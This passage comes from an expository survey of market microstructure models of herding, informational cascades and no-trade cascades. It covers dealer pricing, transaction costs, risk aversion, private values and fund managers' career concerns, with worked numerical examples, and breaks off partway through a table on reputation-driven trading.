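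While the herd lasts, informed traders buy regardless of their signals, so purchases reveal nothing more about whether the event was good or bad, and her estimate stays at 0.591. But purchases show that an event has probably occurred, because without one the informed traders would sell at any price above 1/2. Each purchase triples the odds of an event, so the dealer raises the price, and the herd ends once the ask is more than she is willing to pay. If an event has occurred, this takes seven or eight arrivals on average in the example. After that, a purchase is again evidence about the direction of the news. The dealer learns from trades throughout, so the herd is not a cascade, and the price still converges to the true value.

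In this example, herding starts once purchases lead sales by three, or sales lead purchases by three, and when events are very rare the herd is wrong about 23% of the time. Palazzo's (2011) lecture slides, *Herding in Financial Markets*, give Avery and Zemsky's general result for the limit in which events become extremely rare. If an event occurs, herding is then practically certain, and the probability that it goes the wrong way lies between (1−*p*)²/(*p*²+(1−*p*)²) and 1−*p*. For a 70% signal, that is between 15.5% and 30%. The lower figure is the probability of a wrong cascade at a fixed price, because the price barely moves when events are so rare.

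For the same reason, a wrong herd distorts the price only slightly. Avery and Zemsky proved that the price moves by less than 3*μ*(*p*−½)/(2+*μ*) during a herd, where *μ* is the share of arriving traders who are informed. In the running example the limit is 0.10. A herd of buyers begins when a purchase raises the estimate of traders with bad news above 1/2, and one purchase can raise it to at most 0.60. These traders stop buying when the ask exceeds their estimate, so the price cannot rise above 0.60 either. Event uncertainty can therefore explain why people trade against their own information, but not why prices rise and fall sharply.

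### When the dealer does not know how good the traders are

To get large price swings, Avery and Zemsky added a third kind of uncertainty, about the quality of traders' information. Some informed traders know the value exactly, while others have only weak signals. The traders know how common each kind is but the dealer does not, which Avery and Zemsky call composition uncertainty. A run of purchases could come from many people who know that the asset is valuable, or from poorly informed people copying one another, and the dealer has to rely largely on prior beliefs to decide which is more likely.

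A simpler case, with two values and no herding, shows how the price can go wrong. Suppose the dealer is 95% sure that the informed traders, who make up 40% of arrivals, know the value exactly, when in fact their signals are only 70% accurate. The first ask is 0.744. An informed trader with good news values the asset at 0.70 and doesn't buy, so the only buyers are noise traders. If the first two arrivals are noise traders who buy, the price jumps to 0.896. The informed traders know that these purchases carried no information, so even those with good news still value the asset at 0.70 and sell at the next bid of 0.744. Three in five arriving traders now sell, and the price is likely to fall as abruptly as it rose.

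In Avery and Zemsky's richer example, herding prolongs this kind of error. Simulated prices could move a long way during a herd, producing a bubble and then a crash as the dealer learned what kind of market it was. The general limits still apply. A dealer whose initial beliefs are correct is rarely this wrong, because a type of market that the dealer gives a 5% chance occurs only 5% of the time. Palazzo notes that large deviations require extreme parameter values.

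Simon Gervais showed that uncertainty about the precision of traders' signals can even block the flow of information completely. A dealer who fears traders with very precise signals sets a wide spread, which can keep out traders whose signals are useful but less precise. This does not contradict the proof that cascades are impossible, because that proof assumes that some informed trader is always willing to trade at the quoted prices.

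### Exactly which signals produce herding

For more than a decade, economists believed, based on Avery and Zemsky's article, that herding in a market with a well-behaved price needs unusual information and hardly moves prices. Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, argued that both conclusions came from the article's examples, not from the theory. They kept the same kind of dealer, assumed three possible values and three possible signals, and worked out which signals lead to herding.

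A signal's effect depends on how likely the signal is at each of the three values. A signal is U-shaped if it is more likely at both extremes than in the middle, and hill-shaped if it is less likely at both. Park and Sabourian's example is a financial firm whose competitor, a bank, has just failed. The firm may fail too, be unaffected, or thrive by taking over the bank's customers. Evidence that the two firms' fates are linked is U-shaped, since it makes both failure and success more likely. Evidence that they have little to do with each other is hill-shaped.

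Suppose each of the firm's shares is equally likely to be worth 0, 1/2 or 1. One investor has a U-shaped signal, which occurs with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 at these values. Another has a hill-shaped signal, which occurs with probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. A public announcement then rules out either the worst value or the best one.

| | Price | Estimate with the U-shaped signal | Estimate with the hill-shaped signal |
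|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 0.50 | 0.455 (sells) | 0.455 (sells) |
| Worst value ruled out | 0.75 | 0.833 (buys) | 0.625 (sells) |
| Best value ruled out | 0.25 | 0.143 (sells) | 0.333 (buys) |

The two investors start with the same estimate but then trade in opposite directions. The one with the U-shaped signal thinks the middle value is less likely, so once ruin is ruled out, she gives success a much higher probability than the market does. She sold at 0.50 but buys at 0.75. The one with the hill-shaped signal expects a moderate value, thinks the market has overreacted in both cases, and trades against it.

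In the actual model there are no announcements, and a long series of orders has to make one extreme value very unlikely. Call the public probabilities of the low, middle and high values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, and the probabilities of the signal at those values *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. With equally spaced values, the trader's estimate is above the public one exactly when this sum is positive:

*q*₁*q*₂(*s*₂−*s*₁) + *q*₂*q*₃(*s*₃−*s*₂) + 2*q*₁*q*₃(*s*₃−*s*₁)

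A trader whose signal becomes steadily more likely as the value rises never wants to sell, because no term is ever negative, and one whose signal becomes steadily less likely never wants to buy. Neither can herd or act as a contrarian. For a U-shaped signal, the terms have different signs, and the trading history determines which dominates. After enough purchases, *q*₁ is close to zero and only the middle term is left, which is positive. After enough sales, *q*₃ is close to zero and only the first term is left, which is negative.

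Park and Sabourian proved that a trader can herd only if her signal is U-shaped, and can act as a contrarian only if it is hill-shaped. Either way, the signal must also be more likely at one extreme than at the other, because otherwise she has no reason to trade at the start. Conversely, if such a signal exists, herding or contrarian trading happens with positive probability, provided there are enough noise traders. This condition is needed because she buys only if her estimate is above the ask, not just above the public estimate, and with too many informed traders the spread may be too wide for that.

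Avery and Zemsky's example fits this pattern, since a report of good or bad news is possible at both extreme values but impossible in the middle. Knowing more than the dealer about whether something has happened doesn't cause the herding. Park and Sabourian point out that traders who know whether the value is the lowest also know something the dealer doesn't, but they don't herd if their signals are not U-shaped.

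For their second set of results, which concerns prices, they assume that signals can be ranked from worst to best, with better signals becoming relatively more likely as the value rises. Economists often make this assumption to rule out odd behaviour. Traders with the worst signal then always sell, those with the best always buy, and only those in the middle can change sides. Herding is much more robust here than in the event example, because every purchase makes the lowest value less likely relative to both of the others, which strengthens the case for buying. In the event example, each purchase during a herd makes the lowest value more likely relative to the middle one, which weakens the herd.

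A buying herd therefore continues until there are too many sales, and the more purchases there have been, the more sales it takes to end it. The price can rise almost from the middle value to the highest one during the herd. Contrarian buying ends after enough purchases push the price back up.

To measure the effect on volatility, Park and Sabourian compared the market with an imaginary one in which each informed trader sticks to her initial decision. Once herding begins, purchases raise the price and sales lower it by more than in the imaginary market. The dealer knows that the buyers now include traders with U-shaped signals. Those signals are more likely at the high value than at the middle one, so a purchase is stronger evidence for the high value. The spread is wider for the same reason. Contrarians have the same effect on volatility and the spread, although people usually credit them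 with calming markets.

This volatility is extra only in comparison with a hypothetical market, and it does not violate Avery and Zemsky's limit. Prices still converge to the true value. Park and Sabourian also report Christophe Chamley's finding that large price movements during a herd are extremely unlikely in Avery and Zemsky's own example, even with composition uncertainty. Park and Sabourian's theorems show that herding is possible under much more ordinary conditions, but not how often it happens, which depends on how common U-shaped information is. They think it conceivable that many investors had such information about banks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, but offer no data. Later work used stock exchange records to estimate how common herding is.

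### Large orders that may mean nothing

In all these models, every order is for one unit. Real orders vary in size, and a very large one might come from a well-informed trader or from a fund that urgently needs cash. In *When large trades are not (automatically) news*, Çetin, Lin and Livieri (2026) asked whether prices still converge when large uninformed orders are fairly common.

Their market has a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices, so traders get worse prices on larger orders. The people who post the offers act as the dealer and expect to break even. In each round, several informed traders, who know the value exactly, choose how much to trade. The people posting offers see only the total order, which also includes the noise traders' demand. That demand follows a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has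 extreme values much more often.

How much a large order reveals depends on the distribution of noise demand. Suppose informed traders add one unit to the total order if the value is high and nothing if it is low, and an order of five units arrives. If noise demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the order is about 90 times as likely when the value is high as when it is low, which is strong evidence of a high value. If noise demand follows a Student-t distribution with the same scale and three degrees of freedom, the order is only about 2.2 times as likely. Under that distribution, an order of five would be unusual whether the value is high or low, and a rare burst of noise demand explains it almost as well as informed buying does.

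Çetin and colleagues proved that beliefs still converge to the true value, though more slowly than with normal noise. Orders in each round depend at least slightly, on average, on the value, and this evidence accumulates. In the simple calculation, if informed orders are small, the average evidence per round falls by a third, so reaching a given level of confidence takes about 50% more rounds. Very large orders are informative in their model, but the heavier the tails of uninformed demand, the larger an order must be before it is more likely to be informed than not. They also found that spreads on Apple shares stayed wide for some time after large trades.

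For the theorem, Çetin and colleagues assume that the prices on offer always rise with order size, that informed demand does not become too sensitive to the value too quickly, and that the average information per round settles to a stable rate. With normal noise the first condition holds automatically, but with heavy tails it can fail for some pricing rules. The first condition held in every equilibrium they computed, across seven distributions of the value and four numbers of informed traders. In simulations, beliefs moved towards the true value, and faster with more informed traders, but the runs lasted only five rounds, too few to tell much about a limit.

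Informed demand typically becomes more sensitive to the value as the market learns and the spread narrows. The theorem allows for this as long as the sensitivity does not grow explosively. These traders, like those in Avery and Zemsky's market, pay no commission, so they can profit from any informational advantage, however small.

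## Transaction costs and the end of informed trading (from 1998)

Real traders pay commissions, exchange fees and sometimes taxes, and dealers pay for clearing and settlement. These costs are usually small, but they don't fall along with a trader's gain as the price becomes more accurate. In the running example, a trader with good news values the asset at 0.20 more than the public estimate when the public belief is 0.50. The difference is 0.055 at a belief of 0.90 and less than 0.006 at 0.99. Her signal is just as accurate, but earlier orders have already revealed most of what it could add.

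This difference is her informational advantage. If the public belief is *π* and signals are right with probability *p*, good news gives an advantage of

*π*(1−*π*)(2*p*−1) / (*πp* + (1−*π*)(1−*p*))

The product *π*(1−*π*) approaches zero as *π* approaches 0 or 1, so the informed trader's advantage vanishes as the market becomes sure of either value. Once the advantage is smaller than the cost of a trade, the trader stays out. When every informed trader abstains regardless of their private signal, the remaining orders come from noise traders and carry no information. This no-trade cascade begins before trading has revealed the true value.

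### Hidden information and sudden crashes

*Market Crashes and Informational Avalanches* (Lee, 1998) uses this mechanism to explain why prices sometimes collapse without important news. Informed traders arrive one at a time but can choose when to trade, how much and how often. Each pays a fixed cost the first time she trades, like a fee for opening an account. This fee can keep traders out because they dislike risk, which limits the size of their orders. A trader who didn't mind risk could make any fee worthwhile by placing a big enough order, however small her advantage.

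As the price becomes more certain, traders with mediocre signals stop trading first. They remain in the market but keep their information to themselves, while the few with very strong signals can still trade. This partial cascade can last a long time, with little trading and a steady price. It ends when somebody with a strong enough signal trades against the prevailing opinion. Her order makes everyone less sure of the value, so the people who had been waiting now find it worth paying the fee. They all trade at once, in what Lee called an informational avalanche. Lee named the four phases of a crash boom, euphoria, trigger and panic, where euphoria is the cascade and panic is the avalanche.

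A simplified calculation shows how much information can build up. Suppose the public belief is 0.95, trading one unit costs 0.05, and a hundred people have signals that are right 60% of the time. Bad news gives them an advantage of 0.023 and good news one of 0.016, so none of them trades. Then an order reveals enough bad news to lower the belief to 0.50. The same signals now give an advantage of 0.10, so everyone trades. If the value is 0, about sixty people have bad news and forty have good news. The surplus of twenty bad signals multiplies the odds against the high value by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the price falls almost to 0. If the value is 1, the order was misleading, and the price soon recovers almost to 1.

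Lee's model of the dealer is less convincing. At the start of each round, the dealer sets a single price equal to the expected value given past orders, without allowing for the information in the next order. If the dealer in the running example did this, informed traders would buy or sell at 0.50 and gain 0.20 each, noise traders would lose nothing, and the dealer would lose 0.08 per arrival on average.

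The avalanche also depends on the price staying fixed while the waiting traders rush to trade. Romano (2009), in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, argues that a fully rational dealer would probably not face such a large volume of trades. She also notes that the mechanism can produce a sudden boom as easily as a crash.

### A dealer who covers the cost

To find out whether the cascades themselves depended on Lee's dealer, Romano (2004), in *Learning, Cascades and Transaction Costs*, published in its final form in 2007, put transaction costs into Glosten and Milgrom's market. Her dealers still break even on every trade, but they pay a fixed cost *c* to carry out each order and pass it on to customers:

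ask = expected value given a purchase + *c*

bid = expected value given a sale − *c*

The quotes now cover both the information in the order and the cost of handling it. If no informed trader buys, a purchase carries no information, so the ask is the public estimate plus *c*. This is an equilibrium only if the trader with the best possible news has an advantage no greater than *c*. Otherwise she would buy, and the dealer would lose money at that ask. The same holds for sales and the trader with the worst possible news. All informed trade therefore stops exactly when neither of these two traders has an advantage greater than *c*.

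This condition depends on the cost, the public belief and the strongest signals, but not on how many traders are informed. A larger share of informed traders brings the market to its stopping point sooner but does not move that point closer to the truth.

Avery and Zemsky's proof that cascades cannot start fails here because the quotes always stay at least 2*c* apart. Traders with bad news never buy, so a cascade in which everyone makes the same purchase, as happens at a fixed price, is still impossible.

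It makes little difference who formally pays the transaction cost. In *Transaction costs and informational cascades in financial markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2008), the trader pays a fee or a transaction tax, and a no-trade cascade eventually begins once the gap between purchases and sales is large enough. In their laboratory experiment, such cascades formed where the theory predicts them.

### The running example with a cost of 0.05

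Suppose each trade in the running example costs 0.05. At a belief of 0.50, the ask rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the bid falls from 0.40 to 0.35. An informed trader with good news still values the asset at 0.70 and buys, but her profit falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

| Public belief | Advantage with good news | Advantage with bad news | Informed traders who trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.200 | All |
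| 0.70 | 0.145 | 0.200 | All |
| 0.90 | 0.055 | 0.106 | All with bad news, a few with good news |
| 0.93 | 0.039 | 0.079 | Most with bad news, none with good news |
| 0.97 | 0.017 | 0.037 | None |

When the market is optimistic, bad news is worth more than good news because it contradicts what everyone else believes. Good news stops being worth the trading cost once the market's belief reaches 0.909, but bad news is worth acting on up to 0.959. When the market is pessimistic, bad news stops being worth the cost below 0.091 and good news below 0.041. Nobody trades on information when the belief is above 0.959 or below 0.041.

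When the public belief is between 0.909 and 0.959, every purchase comes from a noise trader, so purchases no longer move the belief, but abstentions do. At a belief of 0.91, for example, someone who doesn't trade is either a noise trader or an informed trader with good news. The probability of an abstention is 0.48 if the value is 1 and 0.32 if it is 0, so an abstention multiplies the odds by 1.5, just as a purchase did at the start. Traders can therefore keep learning that the asset is valuable by seeing that others don't sell it.

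Informed buying fades out gradually before the belief reaches 0.909, because the dealer also has to allow for the information in orders. At a belief of 0.85, someone with good news values the asset at 0.930. If all such traders bought, the break-even ask would be 0.945, more than they would pay. If none did, it would be 0.90, and they would all want to buy. In equilibrium, a little under half of them buy, which brings the ask to 0.930 and leaves them indifferent. The share falls to zero as the belief rises to 0.909.

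Selling fades out in the same way above 0.926. As the belief approaches 0.959, fewer people with bad news sell, and each order or abstention carries less information, until learning has practically stopped. In this example, the belief gets ever closer to 0.959 but does not cross it, as in the limit cascades that Smith and Sørensen described at a fixed price.

When the belief ends up at 0.959, correct updating implies that the value is 1 in 95.9% of cases. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so at most about 4% of these markets stop at the wrong end. In the adoption queue with the same signals, the share of wrong cascades was 15.5%.

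In the final state, the dealer quotes a bid of about 0.91 and an ask of about 1.01, and the ask is more than the asset can be worth. This is possible in the model because its noise traders accept any price. If they didn't, the buying side of the market would close.

### How much the cost matters

If the cost is small, a trader with bad news at the optimistic end has an advantage of roughly (*λ*−1) times the remaining doubt, where *λ* is the likelihood ratio of the strongest signal and the doubt is one minus the public belief. Trade stops when this advantage equals *c*, so the remaining doubt is about

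*c* / (*λ*−1)

In the running example *λ* is 7/3, so the doubt is about three quarters of *c*. Halving the cost roughly halves the share of markets that end up wrong.

| Cost per trade | Belief at which informed trade ends | Markets that end on the wrong side, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9992 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.984 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.959 | 4.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 9.3% |
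| 0.15 | 0.836 | 16.4% |

The transaction cost would therefore have to be about 0.145, or 29% of the opening price, for a market to do as badly as the adoption queue. At a cost of 0.05, the share of markets that can end up wrong falls from about 12% when signals are right 60% of the time to about 2% when they are right 80% of the time.

These figures are for an asset worth either 0 or 1. In general, the effect of a transaction cost depends on its size relative to the gap between the two possible values. Suppose a share trades at about 100 and a trade costs 0.05. If private information concerns a merger that will make the share worth either 95 or 105, the cost is 0.5% of the gap, and informed trading continues until the remaining doubt is below 0.4%. If it concerns a minor contract that will make the share worth either 99.90 or 100.10, the cost is a quarter of the gap, and nobody with a 70%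 signal ever trades on it. Transaction costs therefore do little harm when the possible values are far apart, but they can keep minor news out of the price completely.

Transaction costs also bring back the distinction between bounded and unbounded signals, which made no difference in Avery and Zemsky's market. Romano points out that a cascade never occurs if some traders have perfect information. A trader who knows that the asset is worthless can gain almost the whole price by selling it, so the more the market overvalues it, the more she earns. Learning also never stops if signals can be arbitrarily strong, for the same reason as at a fixed price.

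Costs also make orders less informative before trading stops. Romano shows that without them, competition produces quotes at which each order carries as much information as possible. Suppose half the informed traders have signals that are right 55% of the time and the other half 85%. If both groups bought after good news, the likelihood ratio of a purchase would be 1.5 and the ask would be 0.60. But the first group values the asset at only 0.55, so it stays out, which raises the ratio to 1.61. Competition thus excludes only traders who would make orders less informative, while a transaction cost also excludes traders who would make them more informative.

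A higher cost therefore has two opposing effects on how long informed trading lasts. It moves the stopping points closer together but slows the belief's progress towards them. Romano found that either effect can dominate.

### Costs that keep everyone out

If the cost is high enough, informed traders never trade, whatever the public belief is. This happens when *c* exceeds the largest advantage that any signal can ever give, which Romano shows to be

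(√*λ* − 1) / (√*λ* + 1)

times the gap between the two values. For the 70% signal, the limit is 0.209. It is 0.101 for a signal that is right 60% of the time and 0.5 for one that is right 90% of the time. Markets in which private information is vague are therefore the easiest to shut down.

Good news from the 70% signal is worth most, 0.209, when the public belief is about 0.40, and bad news is worth the same at about 0.60. At 0.50, each gives an advantage of exactly 0.200. At costs between 0.200 and 0.209, therefore, nobody trades when uncertainty is greatest, although some would if the belief were moderately above or below 0.50. At a cost of 0.205, for example, informed traders buy only if the belief is between about 0.33 and 0.46, and sell only if it is between about 0.54 and 0.67. If the belief starts at 0.50, trading never reveals any information, but traders with bad news would start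 selling if a public report moved the belief to 0.60.

Romano stresses this result because cascades elsewhere in the literature begin once the public is fairly sure of something. Glosten and Milgrom's market could also shut down under great uncertainty, but there the noise traders left first. In the running example, the result holds over too narrow a range of costs to matter much. The range is wider for stronger signals, and runs from 0.40 to 0.50 for a signal that is right 90% of the time.

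### Costs that rise with the price

Many real trading costs, including transaction taxes and some commissions, are a percentage of the price, so they are lower when the price is low. With such costs, Romano's dealers quote an ask equal to the expected value given a purchase, divided by 1−*c*, and a bid equal to the expected value given a sale, divided by 1+*c*.

If the cost in the running example is 5% of the price, traders with good news stop buying once the public belief passes 0.9125, and traders with bad news stop selling once it passes 0.9625. But there is no stopping point at the lower end. At a belief of 0.01, good news raises a trader's estimate to 0.023, while the ask is only about 0.016, so she buys. A fixed cost of 0.05 would be five times the asset's expected value at that belief.

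The belief can now get stuck near the wrong value only if the true value is 0. In that case, it gets stuck near 0.96 at most 3.9% of the time. This asymmetry is weaker when the lower value is well above zero. For a share worth either 50 or 100 and a cost of 1%, informed trading ends when the remaining doubt is about 1.5% if the belief is near 100, and about 0.8% if it is near 50.

Romano concludes that cascades should be more common in rising markets than in depressed ones, and should end in crashes more often than in sudden booms. When the price is stuck at 0.96 and the truth comes out, the price rises by 0.04 in about 96% of cases and falls by 0.96 in the rest. Investors would see many long, quiet booms and an occasional collapse. With a fixed cost, they would also occasionally see an asset stuck near 0 suddenly turn out to be valuable. A cost proportional to the price removes that possibility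 if the low value is zero.

One difficulty with this explanation of bubbles is that trading is usually heavy during a bubble. In the running example with a fixed cost, the probability that an arrival trades falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.4 once informed traders have left, while the spread narrows from 0.30 to 0.10. Romano suggests that noise traders who can choose when to trade might respond to the narrower spread, and that total volume could then rise, but her model doesn't include this response.

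### How trading can start again

Like a cascade at a fixed price, a no-trade cascade can end after a little public news. Suppose the transaction cost is fixed at 0.05 and the public belief has settled at about 0.959. If an analyst then publishes an unfavourable report that is right 70% of the time, the belief falls to 0.909, and traders with bad news can again profit from selling. Even a much weaker report would bring some of them back.

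The renewed trading then tests the report. If the value really is 0, the belief falls all the way to the lower stopping point about 57% of the time. If the value is 1 and the report was misleading, this happens only about 0.25% of the time, and otherwise the belief climbs back to 0.959. So one unfavourable report corrects more than half of the wrong booms and almost never reverses a justified one. A favourable report would raise the belief to about 0.98 and keep informed traders out, and a later unfavourable report of the same quality would only cancel it.

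A lower cost can also restart trading. If the fee falls from 0.05 to 0.01, informed traders return and the belief can move on to 0.992.

In Lee's market, traders who stayed out are still present and can act as soon as something changes. In Romano's, a trader who abstains returns to a large pool and is unlikely to get another chance soon. Her information is mostly lost, and further information has to come from new arrivals. A crash after public news should therefore be much more gradual in Romano's model than in Lee's.

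In his master's thesis, *Booms, Busts and Informational Cascades in a Sequential Trade Model*, Possnig (2016) calls it ad hoc to rely on outside news to end a cascade, and looks for a cause within the market itself. His traders differ in how much they value holding the asset, so some keep buying during a cascade. The dealer has a limited stock and can no longer quote the usual price when it runs out, which can end the cascade.

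### When trading costs leave the price as informative as before

Transaction costs don't always make prices less informative. Dávila and Parlatore, in *Trading Costs and Informational Efficiency* (2021), showed that trading costs don't change how informative prices are if investors are alike before they receive their information and don't choose how much of it to acquire.

All their investors trade at the same time and at a single price. Each has a private signal about the value and a personal reason to buy or sell, such as offsetting some other risk. These personal reasons are noise to everyone else, so they have the same effect as the noise traders in the dealer's market. The important difference is that the same investors supply both the information and the noise.

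A simple version shows why the cost drops out. Suppose an investor's wish to buy is *as* + *h* − *kP*, where *s* is her signal, *h* her personal reason, *P* the price, and *a* and *k* fixed numbers. The quantity she buys is this wish divided by *r*, which measures her dislike of risk. A trading cost that grows with the square of the quantity makes her divide by *r* + *c* instead. With many investors, the errors in their signals average out to zero, and the average signal equals the value *V*. If the average personal reason is *H* and purchases must equal sales, then

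(*aV* + *H* − *kP*) / (*r* + *c*) = 0, so *P* = (*aV* + *H*) / *k*

The transaction cost does not appear in the price. If it halves everyone's trades, it halves the effects of both information and personal reasons for trading, so their proportions in the price stay the same. The same price also balances the market under a fixed fee, because the fee keeps out people with only a weak wish to trade, and does so equally among buyers and sellers.

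The result no longer holds if some people respond to the cost more than others. Suppose the noise comes from separate traders who buy an average quantity *N* whatever it costs them. The price then becomes (*aV* + (*r*+*c*)*N*) / *k*, so a higher cost gives more weight to noise. Romano makes a similar assumption, with noise traders who never react to the cost and informed traders who do. If noise traders were the more sensitive group, a cost would make the price more informative. Estimates for New York stocks by Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann, in *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets*, suggest that a tax can have either effect, depending on the stock.

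The two markets also differ in timing. Dávila and Parlatore's investors trade in a single round, so they can't learn from earlier orders. In the dealer's market, traders arrive one after another, and each compares her signal with a price that reflects all the orders before hers. Informed traders' advantage shrinks with every round, while noise traders' reasons for trading remain as strong as before. A cost leaves the balance between information and noise unchanged in the one-round market, but in the dealer's market the balance shifts towards noise until informed trading ends.

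The two conclusions are closer when investors have to pay for their information. Trading costs reduce the profit from knowing something, so investors buy less information, and Dávila and Parlatore find that prices then become less informative even if investors are alike. Their irrelevance result is about how well a market combines information that people already have, which is also the question in Lee's and Romano's models. The answers differ partly because the informed traders in Lee's and Romano's models trade only on their information, so they have no reason to trade when its value falls below the cost of trading.

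## Traders with different stakes in the asset (2004 to 2008)

Trades can also stop revealing information when trading is free. The proof that cascades cannot start assumes that informed traders, like the dealer, want only the highest expected profit, so they buy whenever their estimate of the asset's value is even slightly above the ask. But an investor may also want to get rid of a risky holding, and a fund manager may want to keep her clients. These motives do not weaken as a trader's informational advantage shrinks, so they can eventually decide every order. Unlike a trading fee, they often allow trading to stay brisk.

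### Selling to be rid of the risk

In *Informational cascades with endogenous prices*, Décamps and Lovo (2006) made the informed investors risk-averse and kept the dealers risk-neutral. Each investor arrives with some shares and some money, receives a bounded signal, and orders any whole number of shares. Signals are informative about one part of a share's value, such as this year's profits, but nobody knows anything about the other part, such as profits in the distant future.

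An investor who has no useful signal and can trade any quantity at the expected value sells everything she owns, because shares held at that price carry risk and earn nothing on average. Since she can trade only whole shares, this choice beats the next best one by a definite margin. If she has a bounded signal, it barely changes her estimate once the public is nearly sure about the first part of the value, and the gain from holding one share more or less falls below that margin. She then sells exactly what she owns, whatever her signal is. The dealers know this, so the price is the same for every order size and no longer moves.

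For example, suppose the first part is 1 or 0, with the usual 70% signal. The investor's utility from wealth *w* is −*e*⁻ʷ, so she would accept a sure 0.38 in place of an even chance of 1 or 0. The second part is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. For her, bearing that risk on one share is as bad as losing 0.045 for certain. The table shows her gain, after bad news, from selling one share more than she owns.

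| Public belief | Average gain | Worth to her, given the risk in the first part | Worth to her, given both risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | 0.168 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.106 | 0.039 | −0.006 |

Bad news stops affecting her order at a belief of about 0.88, and good news at about 0.81. If the belief stops at 0.88, it favors the wrong value about 12% of the time. The unknowable risk works like a fee of 0.045, but the risk in the first part also discourages her from trading. Learning therefore stops earlier than with an actual fee of 0.05, which let informed trading continue until the belief reached 0.959. If the standard deviation of the unknowable part were 0.42 instead of 0.3, nobody would ever trade on a 70% signal. Décamps and Lovo likewise find that an endless series of trades can fail to reveal investors' information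 if investors dislike risk strongly, signals are weak, or most of the uncertainty concerns things nobody knows.

The cascade depends on the restriction to whole shares. At a belief of 0.90 and a price of 0.90, an investor with bad news would like to sell a little under half a share more than she owns. If she could, her order would reveal her signal, and earlier models with risk-averse traders and divisible quantities found that orders always stay informative. Whole shares alone do not cause a cascade, since Avery and Zemsky's traders deal in single units and prices converge. The cascade requires risk aversion, whole shares and bounded signals together.

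This also suggests that the effect is larger for assets that can only be bought in large amounts. Halving the smallest possible order halves the gain from a trade but cuts the cost of the unknowable risk to a quarter, so the equivalent fee per share also halves. That fee is tiny for an investor who can buy a single share of a large company, but it may not be for someone who must buy a whole building or a stake in a private firm.

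Romano doubts the practical relevance of the result for a similar reason, and adds that it depends on what traders own. She argues that informed traders who own no shares would keep revealing information to the market. But under the theorem, investors with no shares abstain, because they have nothing to sell and a new position is too risky for so small an advantage. In this cascade, only people with holdings trade, and neither group's behavior reveals any private information.

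The belief can also get stuck earlier, through the confounded learning that Smith and Sørensen described, if different kinds of investor respond to their signals in ways that cancel out. In either case, the price never reaches the true value. Even large orders should leave the price unchanged during a cascade, so Décamps and Lovo suggest looking for cascades in trading data by checking how far orders move the price. They had also shown, in a simpler model, that the same failure can occur when the dealers dislike risk and the investors don't. The failure depends on the two sides having different attitudes to risk, whereas the no-cascade theorem assumes both are indifferent to it.

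### Private values and contagion

People can also value an asset differently for reasons unrelated to its future payoff. One investor may want a share because it offsets a risk in her business, while another needs to reduce her exposure to the same industry. In Cipriani and Guarino's *Herd Behavior and Contagion in Financial Markets* (2008), informed traders have private values of this kind, and an informational cascade arises. All traders with the same preferences then take the same action, with some following the market and others going against it.

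In an earlier version, each trader valued the asset at its expected value multiplied by a personal factor. Suppose the asset is worth 1 or 2, and half the informed traders multiply their estimate by 1.05 and the other half by 0.95. Signals are right 70% of the time. When the public belief in the higher value is 0.92, the expected value is 1.92.

| Trader's factor | Valuation after good news | Valuation after bad news | Order at a price of 1.92 |
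|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.06 | 1.92 (just above the price) | Buys either way |
| 0.95 | 1.87 | 1.74 | Sells either way |

An order now reveals the trader's taste and nothing about the asset, so the dealer has no reason to charge a spread. Trading goes on, but the price stays at 1.92. The belief is wrong 8% of the time, and people then keep trading an asset worth 1 at almost twice its value. In this example, cascades begin when the belief rises above about 0.917 or falls below about 0.046. These bounds are not symmetrical, for the same reason as with fees that are a percentage of the price.

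The no-cascade theorem assumes that a trader's valuation differs from the dealer's only because of information. Here, a lasting difference in taste hides the shrinking difference in information. Décamps and Lovo object that it is unclear what the multiplying factor represents, so they derived differences in valuation from dislike of risk and from initial holdings. Their objection does not extend to the effects of these differences.

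Cipriani and Guarino also let traders deal in two assets and found that information from one market can cause a cascade in the other. Suppose assets A and B are like the one above and have the same value 90% of the time. Orders for B have raised the belief about B to 0.80, where traders still act on their signals, and orders for A have raised the belief about A to 0.92. Dealers in B also watch the market for A, so by Bayes' rule they multiply the odds on B by about 5.1. This raises the belief about B to 0.95, where traders no longer act on their signals and their orders for B reveal no new information.

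The dealers in B have made no mistake, because the orders for A are real evidence. But private signals about B, the only way to discover that B is one of the exceptions, no longer affect its price. If B is worth 1, its price stays at 1.95 indefinitely. Cipriani and Guarino conclude that such spillovers can keep prices away from fundamental values for a long time.

### Fund managers who want to look able

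Much of the money in stock markets belongs to people who pay somebody else to invest it. Institutions held 7.2% of the shares of American companies listed in New York in 1950 and 49.8% in 2002. In *Information Aggregation in Financial Markets with Career Concerns* (2004, final version 2008), Dasgupta and Prat asked what happens to prices when informed traders are fund managers who care about their reputation.

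The dealers break even as usual, and each arriving trader buys or sells one unit. Some managers are skilled and have better signals than the rest, but no manager knows whether she is skilled. When the asset's value becomes known, clients compare it with their manager's trade and revise the probability they give to her being skilled. Her payoff is *β* times her trading profit plus (1−*β*) times that revised probability.

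Suppose half the managers have signals that are right 90% of the time and the other half only guess, so the average signal is right 70% of the time. Managers make up 40% of arrivals, and noise traders buy and sell equally often. If clients expect managers to follow their signals, a correct trade raises the probability that the manager is skilled from 0.50 to 0.64, and an incorrect one lowers it to 0.17. The table describes a manager who has bad news in an optimistic market and must choose between selling and buying.

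| Public belief | Extra expected profit from selling | Expected loss of reputation from selling | Value of reputation at which the two balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.204 | 0.280 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.372 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.454 | 0.055 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.474 | 0.005 |

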